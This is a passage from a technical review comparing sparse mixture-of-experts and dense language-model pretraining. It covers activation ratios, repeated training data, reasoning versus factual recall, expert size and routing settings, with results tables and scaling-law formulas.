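*Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale* (Wael, 2026) reports the same ordering for much smaller models. It compares an MoE model with 21.06 million total and 14.77 million active parameters to two dense models, one matching its active size and the other its total size. Wael trained all three on the same 426 million tokens of simple children's stories and averaged each result over three random seeds.

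| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, same active size | 14.89 million | 14.89 million | 1.6545 |
| MoE, 2 of 4 experts active | 21.06 million | 14.77 million | 1.5788 |
| Dense, same total size | 21.06 million | 21.06 million | 1.5608 |

The MoE model closed about 80% of the difference between the two dense models. Its gap to the larger one narrowed sharply during training but was still 0.018 at the end. This does not contradict Li, Lo and colleagues, because the larger dense model did more computation on the same text, and the MoE model had 70% of its parameters active, well above the range in which they found an advantage for MoE models.

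Wael's MoE model also beat the dense model of the same active size, whereas *Slicing and Dicing* reports no such advantage at 10 or 20 million active parameters without extra training text. The difference may arise because the stories are simple, which makes them easier for a small model to learn than ordinary web text. Results at this size are a poor guide to models hundreds of times larger.

### Whether the best active share is always 20%

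Li, Lo and colleagues found that the best active share was about 20% for all three model sizes and concluded that it hardly depends on size. This contradicts Abnar and colleagues, who found that larger models should be sparser, and Zhao and colleagues, whose law also implies that the best share falls as models grow.

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the StepFun team increased compute along with model size, and more compute raises the best share while greater size lowers it. The formula from Abnar and colleagues gives a best share of about 19% for the 2-billion-parameter series, close to the 20% that the StepFun team found. For the 6.5-billion-parameter series, it gives 13% with the compute budget the team used, but 8% with the smaller series' budget.

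An activation ratio of 13% is still too low. The larger MoE model scored 0.4580 at 13.4% and 0.4543 at 20%. The StepFun team attributes the disagreement to its better-tuned architecture and longer training, and accepts that the optimum may change for models much larger than 7 billion parameters. Because the results cover only a threefold range of model sizes, 20% is a sensible value for models of this size at these budgets, but not a general constant.

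The design rule from Liew and colleagues treats the amount of text as given, so it cannot determine the best share for a fixed training budget.

### Reusing text

At equal total size and compute, an MoE model with 20% of its parameters active needs almost five times as much training text as a dense model. Li, Lo and colleagues proposed training on the same text several times. At 6.5 billion parameters, their best MoE model was trained on 68 billion tokens repeated 4.65 times and scored 0.4590, where lower is better. It would have scored 0.4543 with only new text, so repetition reduced its advantage over the dense model by about a quarter. All the MoE models trained on repeated text at this size, with 11% to 30% of their parameters active, still beat the dense model.

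Repetition lowered some test scores more than the small difference in average loss would suggest. After the team fine-tuned the models to follow instructions, the one trained on reused text scored lower than the one trained on new text on 11 of 16 benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, it scored 24.6%, about what guessing would give, compared with 32.9% for the other model, so it had apparently learned fewer facts.

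Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, studied repetition more systematically. They trained dense and MoE models with 80 million, 200 million and 1 billion active parameters, and up to 8.5 billion total parameters. Every model trained on about 20 tokens per active parameter, but they varied how much of the text was repeated, from none to a tiny sample read 1,024 times.

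Dense models got slightly worse at 8 repetitions of the training data and much worse above 64. MoE models were noticeably worse at 4 and then deteriorated quickly. They stayed ahead of dense models with the same number of active parameters up to 16 repetitions but fell behind at 32. The table gives the results for the smallest size, averaged over five random seeds. The MoE model has 244 million total parameters and uses 4 of its 64 experts for each token.

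| Model with 80 million active parameters | Repetitions | Training loss | Average loss on 11 new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1 | 4.57 | 4.81 |
| Dense | 32 | 4.27 | 5.48 |
| MoE | 1 | 4.26 | 4.46 |
| MoE | 32 | 3.17 | 6.32 |

The MoE model's loss fell on its training text and rose on all other text, which means it was memorizing. The same pattern appeared with web pages, scientific papers, computer code and encyclopedia articles. It also appeared when the researchers made the training run four times as long, so that every model trained on four times as much unique text at each number of repetitions.

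How much a model overfits to repeated data depends mainly on its total parameter count. A dense model with 194 million parameters was about as sensitive to repetition as MoE models with 158 and 244 million total parameters, though the MoE models had only 80 million active. An MoE model's additional parameters help it learn more from new text, but they also give it more capacity to memorize text it has already seen.

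Routing may add to the problem, because each expert processes only part of the text. In the 32-repetition run above, the model had 50 million different tokens, and the average expert processed about 3 million of them repeatedly. Jha and colleagues found that the router's assignments settle early. When training was 10% complete, 60% of tokens kept the same top expert from one checkpoint to the next, and by the end more than 95% did. Repetition also made the model depend more on individual experts. Going from 1 to 32 repetitions increased the damage from removing one expert by a factor of 2.3 in models with 128 experts, but only 1.1 in models with 16.

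These models are small, and their training settings were not ideal. The learning rate rose for the first 2,000 steps, which is about half of the shortest runs, judging by the checkpoint times in the paper. That may be why the losses are so high. With larger, better-tuned models, dense models could well overtake MoE models at a different number of repetitions. The order in which the two deteriorate is more reliable, since it was the same at all three sizes.

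### Whether the two studies on reuse conflict

The two studies mostly agree on the measurements. Li, Lo and colleagues reused text fewer than five times in their best models and never more than about eight times. Jha and colleagues also found MoE models ahead in that range. Both studies found that repetition starts to hurt within the first few passes.

They also compared the MoE model with different dense models. Jha and colleagues used a dense model of the same active size, which has fewer parameters to memorize with. Li, Lo and colleagues used one of the same total size, which should overfit about as easily if both models repeat the text equally often. In their test, however, the dense model was trained on its text only once, so repetition harmed only the MoE model, which still performed better.

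The first version and the conference version of the StepFun study, *Can Mixture-of-Experts Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resources?* (Li, Lo and colleagues, 2025), differ on the effect of repeating training data. The first version reported that MoE models trained on the same text twice did better than those trained on new text, and that further passes did minimal harm. It suggested that routers benefit from repeated text. The conference version drops this explanation. It reports that MoE models may tolerate about two passes, but that two passes did not beat new text at the best active share, and that further passes made the 7-billion-parameter models consistently worse. The newer evidence supports the revised account.

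Reused text can replace new text only if the model is not too sparse. To match a dense model in total size, compute and amount of distinct text, an MoE model has to train on its text roughly as many times as the ratio of its total to active parameters. That means about five passes if 20% of parameters are active, about twenty at 5%, and more than thirty at 3%. Jha and colleagues found that MoE models lose their advantage somewhere between 16 and 32 passes. Very sparse models, which save the most compute when memory and text are plentiful, are therefore the least suitable when both are scarce.

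Developers can limit the damage from repeating training data. Jha and colleagues tried randomly switching off parts of the network during training, either single values (dropout) or the whole output of a feed-forward layer. With strong settings, MoE models beat dense ones even at 64 repetitions. But these settings made models worse when there was little repetition, and none worked as well as training on new text. Stronger weight decay, a common method that shrinks the parameters during training, made almost no difference at the strengths they tested.

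Mixing in other text can help too. When the researchers combined repeated scientific papers with new web pages, the harm from repetition shrank as the share of web pages grew. The harm from repeated code did not shrink, perhaps because code has less in common with web text. Filtering less strictly is another option. In their tests, a single pass over unfiltered web text gave better results than 32 passes over a heavily filtered selection, although they expect something in between to be best.

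No study has yet tested the hardest case for MoE models, in which memory and text are both fixed and compute keeps growing. The dense model could then also train on its text several times, which Li, Lo and colleagues did not allow. The dense model would probably do better, because the joint law favors dense models on long runs at a fixed total size even when all the text is new, and an MoE model would need more passes over the text to use the same compute. Dropout would have to be tuned separately for each model, since it can change the result.

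## The case that reasoning depends on active computation

Most of the evidence for sparsity comes from training loss. A model that remembers more names, dates and set phrases predicts many tokens better, so its loss can fall even if it gets no better at multi-step problems. Some researchers therefore argue that scaling laws fitted to loss overstate how much sparsity helps reasoning. In their view, stored parameters mostly add knowledge, while reasoning depends on how much computation a model does for each token.

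The claim about knowledge has held up well, but the one about reasoning is harder to judge because the main experiments behind it changed the training compute or the amount of text per parameter along with the number of active parameters.

### Memorization and reasoning in small models

Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, gave the argument a theoretical basis. They asked whether a single-layer transformer can tell if a two-step path connects two given points in a graph. A dense model can do this if its width, the length of its vectors, equals the number of points V. For an input of length N, a model narrower than roughly V/log N cannot, however many experts it has. An MoE model with K experts and the same total parameters as the dense model must be narrower by a factor of √K, so it fails once K exceeds about (log N)².

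The proof allows any computation after the attention layer, so a larger dense feed-forward layer would not help a narrow model either. The MoE model is limited by its smaller width, which makes room for the experts. Under this theorem, adding experts without reducing the width does no harm. The result does not cover models with many layers or models that write out intermediate steps.

In theory, MoE models can memorize with fewer active parameters than dense models. Suppose a model has to learn arbitrary yes-or-no labels for n random sequences. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a dense model needs about n parameters, all of them active. An MoE model of width m needs about as many in total, but only about √(nm) active ones. With a billion sequences and a width of 1,000, that is about a million active parameters instead of a billion.

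Experiments on artificial tasks showed the same split between recall and reasoning. Jelassi and colleagues trained models on phone books with up to 3 million entries and recorded the largest book each model could recall with 90% accuracy. That size rose with total parameters, even when the router picked only 2 of 64 experts. One MoE model with 42 million active parameters recalled more than a dense model ten times that size. When models had to find the shortest path in a graph of 50 nodes, adding experts helped little, and accuracy rose with active parameters.

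The team then trained language models on about 63 billion tokens of general or mathematical text. At equal total size, MoE models matched dense ones on factual questions but did worse on commonsense and mathematics. The MoE models were at a disadvantage in this comparison because they did much less computation. At equal perplexity, they were better on facts and about as good on reasoning, so the reduction in loss from sparsity carried over to reasoning.

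### The grid of experts, widths and active experts

Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, make a stronger claim: beyond some point, adding experts makes reasoning worse even though the loss keeps falling. They trained models with 16 layers and combined three settings:

- a width of 512, 1,024 or 2,048
- 8 to 256 experts per layer, doubling each time
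- 2, 4, 8 or 16 active experts per token

They ran every combination at the two smaller widths and a selection at the largest. Each model trained on the same 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of them mathematics.

The memorization tests were TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely ending to a passage. The reasoning tests were GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and a harder variant called GSM-Plus. These labels are open to dispute, since Jelassi and colleagues counted HellaSwag as a reasoning task.

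With width and the number of active experts fixed, adding experts always lowered the loss on both training and held-out text. Scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag improved as the loss fell. Scores on the mathematics tests rose at first and then fell as experts were added, and models with more active parameters reached a higher peak. Among models with the same training loss, those with more active experts did better on mathematics, while TriviaQA and HellaSwag scores hardly depended on sparsity.

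The best activation ratio for mathematics also depended on the number of active parameters. Sparser models did better throughout when that number was small, but denser models overtook them when it was large. A second set of models, trained mostly on Python code, showed the same pattern on two programming tests. However, those models were trained on the code four times, and Jha and colleagues found that repetition harms MoE models more than dense ones, so repetition may explain some of the sparser models' decline on those tests.

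### The peak near 20 tokens per parameter

Nakamura and colleagues attribute the decline to the ratio of training tokens to total parameters. Mathematics scores peaked at about 20 tokens per parameter. Below that, they suggest, each expert is trained on too little text to learn to reason, although it can still store facts. At the same ratio, models with more active experts did better on mathematics.

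Every model in the grid trained on the same 125 billion tokens, so 20 tokens per parameter means about 6 billion total parameters. The table shows which designs are close to that size, with 6.4 billion parameters counting only their experts.

| Width | Experts per layer | Activation ratio, 2 active | Activation ratio, 8 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 256 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| 1,024 | 64 | 3.1% | 12.5% |
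| 2,048 | 16 | 12.5% | 50% |

If the peak depends on total size, the best activation ratio could be anywhere from 0.8% to 50%. This would also explain why denser models did better only when the active part was large. The narrowest models reach 6.4 billion parameters only at the top of the tested range, so they never have too many experts, while the widest models exceed that size once they have more than 16 experts.

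The team also trained a model of width 2,048, with 2 of 16 experts active, on a trillion tokens instead of 125 billion, which raised its tokens per total parameter from just under 20 to roughly 150. Its GSM8K score rose from 31.8% to 36.3%, and its TriviaQA score rose from 27.9% to 53.5%. The peak at 20 tokens per parameter therefore indicates the best model size for 125 billion tokens, not the best amount of training for a given model.

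The longer run was eight times as long as the shorter one but, going by the published sizes of the data sets, contained only about twice as much mathematics. Most of the additional text came from the web. The small gain on GSM8K therefore doesn't show that reasoning benefits little from more text. Nakamura and colleagues accept that with more training text, the optimum could move toward sparser models, even for reasoning.

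The case for active computation has a different weakness, which is that the models that reasoned better also used more training compute. At a width of 2,048, a model with 8 active experts does roughly three times as much computation per token as one with 2, and both trained on the same number of tokens. A developer with a fixed budget would have to train the model with 8 active experts on about a third as much text, and the study did not test that.

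The learning rate may also have made the sparsest models look worse. In separate runs with 16 experts, the team found that lower learning rates gave better mathematics scores at the same training loss. The main grid used one peak learning rate for every model, but according to the formula in *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity*, going from 2 of 8 experts to 2 of 256 lowers the best rate by more than a third. The sparsest models therefore probably trained at too high a rate, which would have hurt their reasoning in particular. The team varied the rate for only one number of experts, so the size of this effect is unknown.

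### Reinforcement learning and repeated sampling

Developers usually train a model further before using it for reasoning, and this might close a gap seen after pretraining. Nakamura and colleagues tested this with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a question and rewards those that score better than the rest. They trained each model for 15 passes through the GSM8K training problems. Scores rose overall, but models with too many experts still did worse than those with fewer. Training on a different set of mathematics problems gave the same result.

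They also had each model answer every question 128 times and took the most common answer. This raised scores but did not remove the decline. With still more samples, the decline shrank for models with 8 active experts and grew for models with 2. Activating more experts only at test time did not help either. A model trained with 2 of 128 experts active did best with 2 when they combined its sampled answers.

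The result for reinforcement learning is less certain than the one for sampling. To check whether the models had overfitted to GSM8K, the team removed the GSM8K practice problems and text derived from them from the pretraining data. The decline remained for single answers and majority votes, but the pattern after reinforcement learning changed somewhat, and the team did not explain why. The experiments also used short answers, at most 1,024 tokens, so they do not show what happens when a developer trains a sparse model to reason at length.

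### Whether other tests show the same gap

Abnar and colleagues, whose pretraining law favors sparse models, also compared their models on tasks after giving them a few worked examples. Models with the same loss did about equally well on language understanding, commonsense and world knowledge, whatever their sparsity. But on reading comprehension tests such as SQuAD and CoQA, where the answer depends on a passage in the prompt, denser models did slightly better than sparse ones with the same loss.

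Abnar and colleagues suggest that sparse models do worse because they use less computation per token, but they did not establish this. Another possible reason is that the passage supplies the facts, so storing more knowledge helps less. A sparse model usually has a lower loss than a dense model with the same active size, so the gap does not mean that it is worse at reading comprehension. *MobileMoE* reports its largest gains over dense models of similar active size on knowledge and reading. On reasoning, the largest MobileMoE model scored below Qwen3.5-2B, a dense model with about twice as many active parameters. The models come from different developers, so training data may account for some of the differences.

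Ling-mini-beta had mixed results against the dense model trained on the same text. The dense model scored much higher on the hard reasoning tasks in BBH, 48.0 to 35.7. But Ling-mini-beta scored higher on MATH, a set of competition problems, 29.8 to 23.7, and on Multi-LogiEval, a test of logical reasoning, 61.3 to 55.6. It was about a point behind on GSM8K and about three points ahead on average in code. If low active computation harmed reasoning in general, Ling-mini-beta should have scored lower on MATH and Multi-LogiEval too. It was also trained on about 57 tokens per total parameter, which is enough by Nakamura and colleagues' account.

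### Evidence from 2026

The pattern for knowledge extends to the largest open models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters on 1,400 factual questions, ranging from well known to very obscure. Among MoE models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in factual recall, and active parameters explained 41%. Newer models recalled no more than older ones of the same size, so better training methods have evidently not reduced the number of parameters needed to store obscure facts.

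There is much less direct evidence on reasoning in larger models. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) reports that active parameters predict performance better than total parameters when a model has to combine several facts from its prompt. But the study covers only four model configurations from different families, with 15 trials per condition. This is too little data to separate the effect of active size from that of training.

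A more careful comparison suggests instead that adding experts improves reasoning even when the number of active parameters is fixed. In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026) trained models at Meta with 0.3, 0.6 and 1 billion active parameters and up to 16 experts stored for each one used. At equal training compute, more experts improved the average of BBH and GSM8K at all three sizes. With a budget of 5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, models with 0.3 billion active parameters and at least 8 experts stored for each one used beat a dense model with 1 billion parameters.

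This result rules out the simplest version of the view, that reasoning depends only on active parameters. It is compatible with the idea that reasoning needs enough training tokens per total parameter. At the smallest size, the budget allows about 280 billion tokens, or more than 200 per total parameter when the model has 8 experts for each active one. The study tested no activation ratio below about 6%, so it does not cover designs as sparse as Ling-mini-beta.

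Chen and colleagues also raised computation per token without storing or activating more parameters. Their looped models send each token through the same middle layers several times. They compared a looped MoE model with 1.3 billion total parameters to an ordinary one with 2.9 billion, both trained with the same compute.

| Model | Passes | Inference computation | BBH | GSM8K | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
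| Ordinary MoE, 2.9B total | 1 | 1.0 | 29.8 | 42.9 | 46.9 | 39.8 |
| Looped MoE, 1.3B total | 1 | 0.4 | 18.6 | 10.5 | 29.2 | 18.2 |
| Looped MoE, 1.3B total | 2 | 0.8 | 26.7 | 30.0 | 37.6 | 24.1 |
| Looped MoE, 1.3B total | 3 | 1.1 | 30.1 | 41.0 | 41.6 | 25.6 |
| Looped MoE, 1.3B total | 5 | 1.8 | 31.8 | 41.2 | 42.2 | 27.0 |

With three passes, the looped model does about as much computation per token as the larger model and roughly matches it on the two reasoning tests. It is still 14 points behind on TriviaQA, and two more passes hardly help. This is the clearest experimental support for the idea that reasoning depends on computation and knowledge on storage.

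Two features of the experiment exaggerate the contrast. The team trained the looped model to use several passes, so its score with one pass is artificially low. The looped model also trained on about half as many tokens as the larger model, which may account for some of its missing knowledge. Looping can supply the extra computation, so a developer may be able to improve reasoning without activating more experts.

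### Comparing models at equal inference computation

Defenders of sparse models can reply that these models use less computation per token. With the computation that its dense counterpart uses for one answer, Ling-mini-beta could generate a much longer chain of reasoning, or generate several answers and choose the most common. On this argument, a fair test would hold the total computation per question constant, instead of the number of tokens or answers.

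The reply applies only when the models being compared have different active sizes. It does not explain the decline that Nakamura and colleagues found when they added experts. Models with the same width and the same number of active experts use about the same compute per token, so those with fewer total experts could reason for just as long.

*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) offers the most direct support. Prucs, Csutora and colleagues ran 19 open models on five tests of mathematics and science and estimated the FLOPs each model used per question, including the cost of attention over long answers. MoE models generally had the highest accuracy for a given amount of computation. Their lead was clearest on hard tests that need long answers, such as the AIME and HMMT mathematics competitions and the graduate-level science questions in GPQA.

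However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of sparsity, because the MoE models came from only two developers, Qwen and OpenAI, and differed from many of the dense ones in training data and methods. Prucs and colleagues also found that extra computation stopped helping beyond a point that depended on the task, so a model that needs little computation per token cannot make up for every weakness by generating more tokens. Nearly all the models used more computation on questions they got wrong than on those they got right.

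Abnar and colleagues tested whether MoE models gain more from longer reasoning. They gave Qwen1.5 models ten worked GSM8K examples, rewritten to different lengths, because longer examples led the models to write longer answers. Accuracy rose roughly in line with answer length, from 20% to 70% for the dense model with 14 billion parameters and from 1% to 5% for the dense model with 0.5 billion. The only MoE model tested, which has 2.7 billion active parameters, gained more accuracy per word than the trend among dense models predicted for a model with that many active parameters.

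The MoE models' larger gain per word may only reflect their greater overall ability, rather than a particular advantage in using long answers. Among the dense models, stronger ones gained more per word, and an MoE model is usually stronger than a dense one with the same active size. Even so, a developer choosing between the two at the same cost per token would get more from the MoE model.

The sampling results from Nakamura and colleagues are less encouraging, since drawing more samples made the decline larger for models with 2 active experts. But majority voting only selects among short answers, while a long chain of reasoning lets a model build on earlier steps. None of these studies trains dense and MoE models on the same text, teaches both to reason at length and compares them at equal inference computation.

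Such a test would also need a way to measure the cost of running each model. Attention takes up a larger share of the computation in longer answers, and sparsity saves nothing there. *The qs Inequality* (2026) adds that memory traffic and communication between chips can cancel an MoE model's FLOP savings during inference, so its tokens may not be cheaper to generate.

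## Whether expert size and other design choices explain the gains

Besides the activation ratio, the designer of an MoE model chooses how large to make the experts, whether to share some of them, how much computation to give attention and how to train the router. If the sparse models in a study also had better settings for these, gains attributed to sparsity could come from those settings instead. Expert size is the most likely alternative explanation, and the one researchers disagree about most.

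### The 2024 law for small experts

*The power of fine-grained experts* (2025) uses an example to explain why small experts might help. In the example, a model processes text on three topics in three languages. If each token uses one expert, the model needs nine experts, one for every combination of topic and language. If each token uses two experts of half the size, the model needs six, three for topics and three for languages. The six small experts have a third as many parameters in total as the nine large ones.

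Krajewski and colleagues measured the effect in more than 100 runs, on models with 129 million to 3.7 billion parameters and 16 to 130 billion training tokens. Every MoE model stored 64 times as many expert parameters as it used per token, and granularity ranged from 1 (experts as wide as a dense feed-forward layer) to 16. They fitted this law, in which N is total parameters:

L = (2.1/G^0.58 + 18.1)/N^0.115 + 30.8/D^0.147 + 0.47

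Raising G shrinks only the first fraction, so smaller experts always lower the predicted loss. The constant 18.1 limits this gain. Krajewski and colleagues included it because they thought a sparse model was unlikely to beat a dense model with the same total number of parameters.

For a model with 1 billion active and 43 billion total parameters, trained on 29 billion tokens, the law gives a loss of 2.57 at G = 1, 2.50 at G = 4 and 2.47 at G = 16. Splitting the experts further could not bring the loss below 2.45. Raising G from 1 to 16 lowers the loss about as much as doubling the compute.

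The router has to score every expert, so using more, smaller experts requires extra computation that this formula leaves out. When the team added the router's FLOPs, the best granularity became finite and rose with the compute budget, from 8 at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs to 32 at 6 × 10²¹ and 64 at 6 × 10²⁴. The values above 16 are extrapolations. The team observed a decline in performance at G = 64 in one very narrow model, with vectors of 256 numbers. By their parameter formula, the router in each layer of that model was twice as large as the active experts.

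### The U-shaped curve

Tian and colleagues found that experts can be too small even when the router's overhead is ignored. They increased the number of experts from 64 to 512 while shrinking each one to keep total parameters and computation per token the same. At every compute budget from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs, loss fell and then rose, with the minimum near G = 12 as they define it. The curve is shallow there. By their joint law, at an activation ratio of 3.1%, choosing 8 or 16 instead of 12 lowers the efficiency leverage by about 1%, and choosing 4 lowers it by 11%.

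The Ling team suggests three reasons for the conflict with the 2024 law: the definition of granularity, the tuning of each run and the sparsity of the baseline. The definition explains most of the conflict. The Ling optimum is an expert of width d/6, where d is the length of the model's vectors. The narrowest experts in the main 2024 sweep had a width of d/4, so that sweep ended before the point where the Ling team saw loss rise. Both studies covered widths between d and d/4 and found that narrower experts were better in that range. The estimated gains are also similar, equivalent to about 27% more compute under the 2024 law and 36% under the Ling law.

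The other two reasons are less convincing. Krajewski and colleagues repeated their study with 16 times as many stored expert parameters as active ones, rather than 64 times, and their main findings held. The Ling baseline, at 32, lies between the two. As for tuning, the Ling team later found that splitting experts hardly changed the best learning rates and batch sizes.

The best granularity depends on routing quality. When Tian and colleagues cut the weight of the load-balancing penalty from 0.01 to 0.001, the best granularity fell to between 6 and 8, and performance got worse overall. A poor router cannot use hundreds of small experts well, so a better one might make still smaller experts worthwhile.

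In the sweep, a third of the active experts were also shared experts at every granularity, at least twice the proportion that worked best in the team's own tests. The best expert size could differ somewhat with a single shared expert, as in Ling-mini-beta.

### Later measurements of expert size

Other studies define granularity in still other ways, so the table converts their results to expert width. The conversions for *Slicing and Dicing*, by Li and colleagues, and for the study by Sarkar and colleagues assume that a dense feed-forward layer has the usual width of 4d.

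| Study | Range tested | Best expert width |
|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | 4d to d/4 | d/4, the narrowest in the main sweep |
| Tian and colleagues | d to d/8 | about d/6 |
| Liew and colleagues | d/2 to d/16 | d/4 to d/8 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1 to 20 active experts | about d/2, with 7 active |
| Li and colleagues, 50 million active parameters | 4d to d/16 | d to 2d |
| Li and colleagues, 300 million active parameters | 4d to d/16 | d/2 or narrower |
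| Sarkar and colleagues | 4d to d/2 | d, with little change at d/2 |

The studies all favor experts narrower than a standard feed-forward layer, but the best widths differ by more than a factor of ten. Part of this spread is noise, because the loss changes little near the best width. In the tests by Liew and colleagues, experts of width d/2 raised the loss by 0.7% in a small model and 1.0% in a larger one. Losses for widths from d/4 to d/16 differed by at most 0.6%, and changing the random seed could move the loss by about 0.4%.

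The disagreement between *Slicing and Dicing* and the Ling team is larger. Li and colleagues found that the best expert width shrinks as active parameters increase and hardly depends on total parameters. If that trend continued, large models would reach the Ling optimum. But the Ling team found the same optimum even in its smallest models, which had about 14 million active parameters outside the vocabulary tables.

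Li and colleagues attribute this to the Ling team's method, which tied the number of experts to their size. That explanation is weak because Li and colleagues also found their own optimum by varying number against size at a fixed total. Training length may matter more, though nobody has tested this directly. Li and colleagues used about 20 tokens per active parameter, whereas the Ling team trained its models for longer, which gives a router more time to learn to use many small experts.

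Sarkar and colleagues included expert size in a law for sparse models, using the 2024 definition of G and counting sparsity S in parameters. The size of the experts affects one term:

0.712/((1 − S)^0.557 × N^0.170 × G^0.951)

For a model with 10 billion total parameters, 95% of them inactive, this term is 0.075 at G = 1, 0.020 at G = 4 and 0.010 at G = 8. Raising G from 1 to 4 therefore lowers the loss by 0.055, compared with only 0.015 when 50% of the parameters are inactive. Because small experts help sparser models more, a study that uses only large experts will underestimate the value of sparsity.

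The formula predicts that loss keeps falling as G rises, but the measured losses fell only up to G = 4, then flattened or rose slightly at G = 8. The predicted gain from G = 4 to G = 8, 0.010 in the example, is close to the law's typical error of 0.008 on held-out runs, so a good overall fit is not evidence that experts should be even smaller. *MoE-ViE* (2026), a study of image and video models, also found that gains leveled off once experts were narrower than a quarter of the dense layer.

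### Shared experts and early dense layers

To test shared experts, Tian and colleagues kept 12 experts active and varied how many of them were shared, from none to 10. Sharing two worked best up to about 10²⁰ FLOPs, and sharing one, the lowest nonzero number they tried, worked best at larger compute budgets. Sharing none was usually worse than sharing a small number. They therefore recommend a single shared expert for large training runs.

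Zhao and colleagues also found that models with shared experts did better than models without them. Their best share was 31% of active experts, but the loss varied by less than 0.001 between 13% and 31%. But in Li and colleagues' tests, a shared expert that took up an eighth, a quarter or half of the active feed-forward width left the loss unchanged or made it slightly worse. An eighth is close to the share the Ling team favored, so the size of the shared expert does not explain the difference. Mixing experts of two sizes in one layer did not help either.

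Many developers make the first few layers dense because routers in those layers distribute tokens unevenly among experts. The Ling team tried this in 60-layer models, making the first one, two or three layers dense while keeping the computation per token the same, and efficiency barely changed. The best number of dense layers rose from zero at 10¹⁸ FLOPs to two or three at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The main benefits of using dense layers were more even routing and fewer stored parameters.

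### Dividing computation between attention and experts

In March 2026, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts*, proposed a law for how much computation should go to the experts and how much to attention. Three of the researchers had also worked on the Ling study. They trained models with 3 active experts out of 17, 33, 65 or 129, one of the three being shared, and varied r, the FLOPs in the experts divided by the FLOPs in attention, from 0.2 to 1.5. The best ratio followed

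r = 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ × A^−1.23 × C^(0.24 × A^0.21)

where A is the activation ratio. The paper sometimes describes C as compute per token, but the formula gives ratios in the tested range only if C is the whole training budget. The table shows the share of this computation that attention should get, which is 1/(1 + r).

| Activation ratio | 10¹⁸ FLOPs | 10²⁰ FLOPs | 10²¹ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.6% (3 of 17) | 64% | 45% | 36% |
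| 4.6% (3 of 65) | 65% | 51% | 44% |
| 2.3% (3 of 129) | 62% | 49% | 43% |

As budgets grow, the experts should get more of the computation. This shift is faster in denser models, where r rises by 47% with each tenfold increase in compute, compared with 29% in the sparsest. Li, Jiang and colleagues suggest that extra expert computation in a very sparse model goes to only a few experts and soon stops helping. Within the tested budgets, the budget affects r far more than the activation ratio does.

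The trend also results partly from how the team chose the optimum. When the lowest-loss ratio fell as compute rose, they treated this as noise and chose another ratio that fitted the expected trend, provided its loss was within 0.001 of the lowest. The paper's second formula, which is for the loss, is printed with a constant of 13.7. That cannot be right, because guessing at random among the models' 128,000 tokens gives a loss of 11.8.

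If noticeably different ratios can have losses within 0.001 of each other, the exact division hardly matters. Tian and colleagues found the same. Their models did best with 30% to 40% of FLOPs in attention, but any share from 20% to 50% made little difference. For their baseline design at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, the newer law recommends 47%, which is within that range.

More extreme proportions can increase loss. Liew and colleagues compared tiny models with about 33 million total and 6.4 million active parameters. Attention held 57% of the active parameters in one design and 25% in the other, which was narrower and had more and smaller active experts. The best model of the second design had a 1.7% higher loss, although total and active parameters were nearly equal. The designs also differed in activation ratio, so attention's share may not fully explain the difference.

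### Batch size, learning rate and routing balance

In a sparser model, each expert trains on fewer tokens per update. Tian and colleagues fitted a rule for the batch size of MoE models, 0.0694 × C^0.3644 tokens, where C is compute in FLOPs. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, this gives about 1.35 million tokens. The average expert receives 84,000 of them when 4 of 64 experts are active, and 10,500 when 2 of 256 are active. This is probably why MoE models need larger batches and lower learning rates than dense models at large budgets. Settings copied from a dense model would make sparse models look worse than they are.

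Uneven routing makes the problem worse, because the neglected experts get even fewer tokens. Li and colleagues tested a balancing method that raises or lowers each expert's routing probability in steps of 0.001. It was harmless with up to 128 experts but hurt models with many more. With 1,024 experts the average probability is about 0.001, so a single step can double it. A study that used this step size throughout would find a penalty for large pools of experts caused by the balancing method, not by sparsity.

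The worst results came from combining a very weak balancing penalty with no adjustment of probabilities. Other settings made little difference. Processing every token, instead of dropping those that exceed an expert's capacity, gave a small but consistent gain that disappeared at 1,024 experts.

Sarkar and colleagues needed a more elaborate router to keep training stable. It adds random noise when shortlisting experts, then picks from the shortlist using the scores and a balancing adjustment, so experts that would otherwise narrowly miss selection still receive some tokens. No study has measured how much improving the router would change the estimated benefit of a low activation ratio, since the Ling team weakened its balancing only in the test of expert size.

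### The size of each effect

The table ranks the design choices by their effect, measured in compute. Where a study reports only loss, the compute figure comes from the earlier estimate that a 0.1% reduction in loss is equivalent to about 2% more compute.

| Design choice | Change | Approximate effect on compute |
|---|---|---|
| Activation ratio | 12.5% to 0.8%, at 10²⁰ FLOPs | factor of 2.0 to 2.5 |
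| Expert width | 4d to d/4 | factor of 2 |
| Expert width | d to d/6 | factor of 1.4 |
| Proportions of attention and experts | extreme to moderate, in tiny models | up to a factor of 1.4 |
| Learning rate and batch size | adjusted for the activation ratio | 2% to 3% |
| Shared experts | 13% to 31% of active experts | about 1% or less |
| Attention's share of FLOPs | 20% to 50% | very small |
| First layers | MoE to dense | very small |

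Routing balance is not in the ranking because the studies do not report its effect in a form that can be converted. A failure to balance routing could rank high, but reasonable settings perform about equally well.

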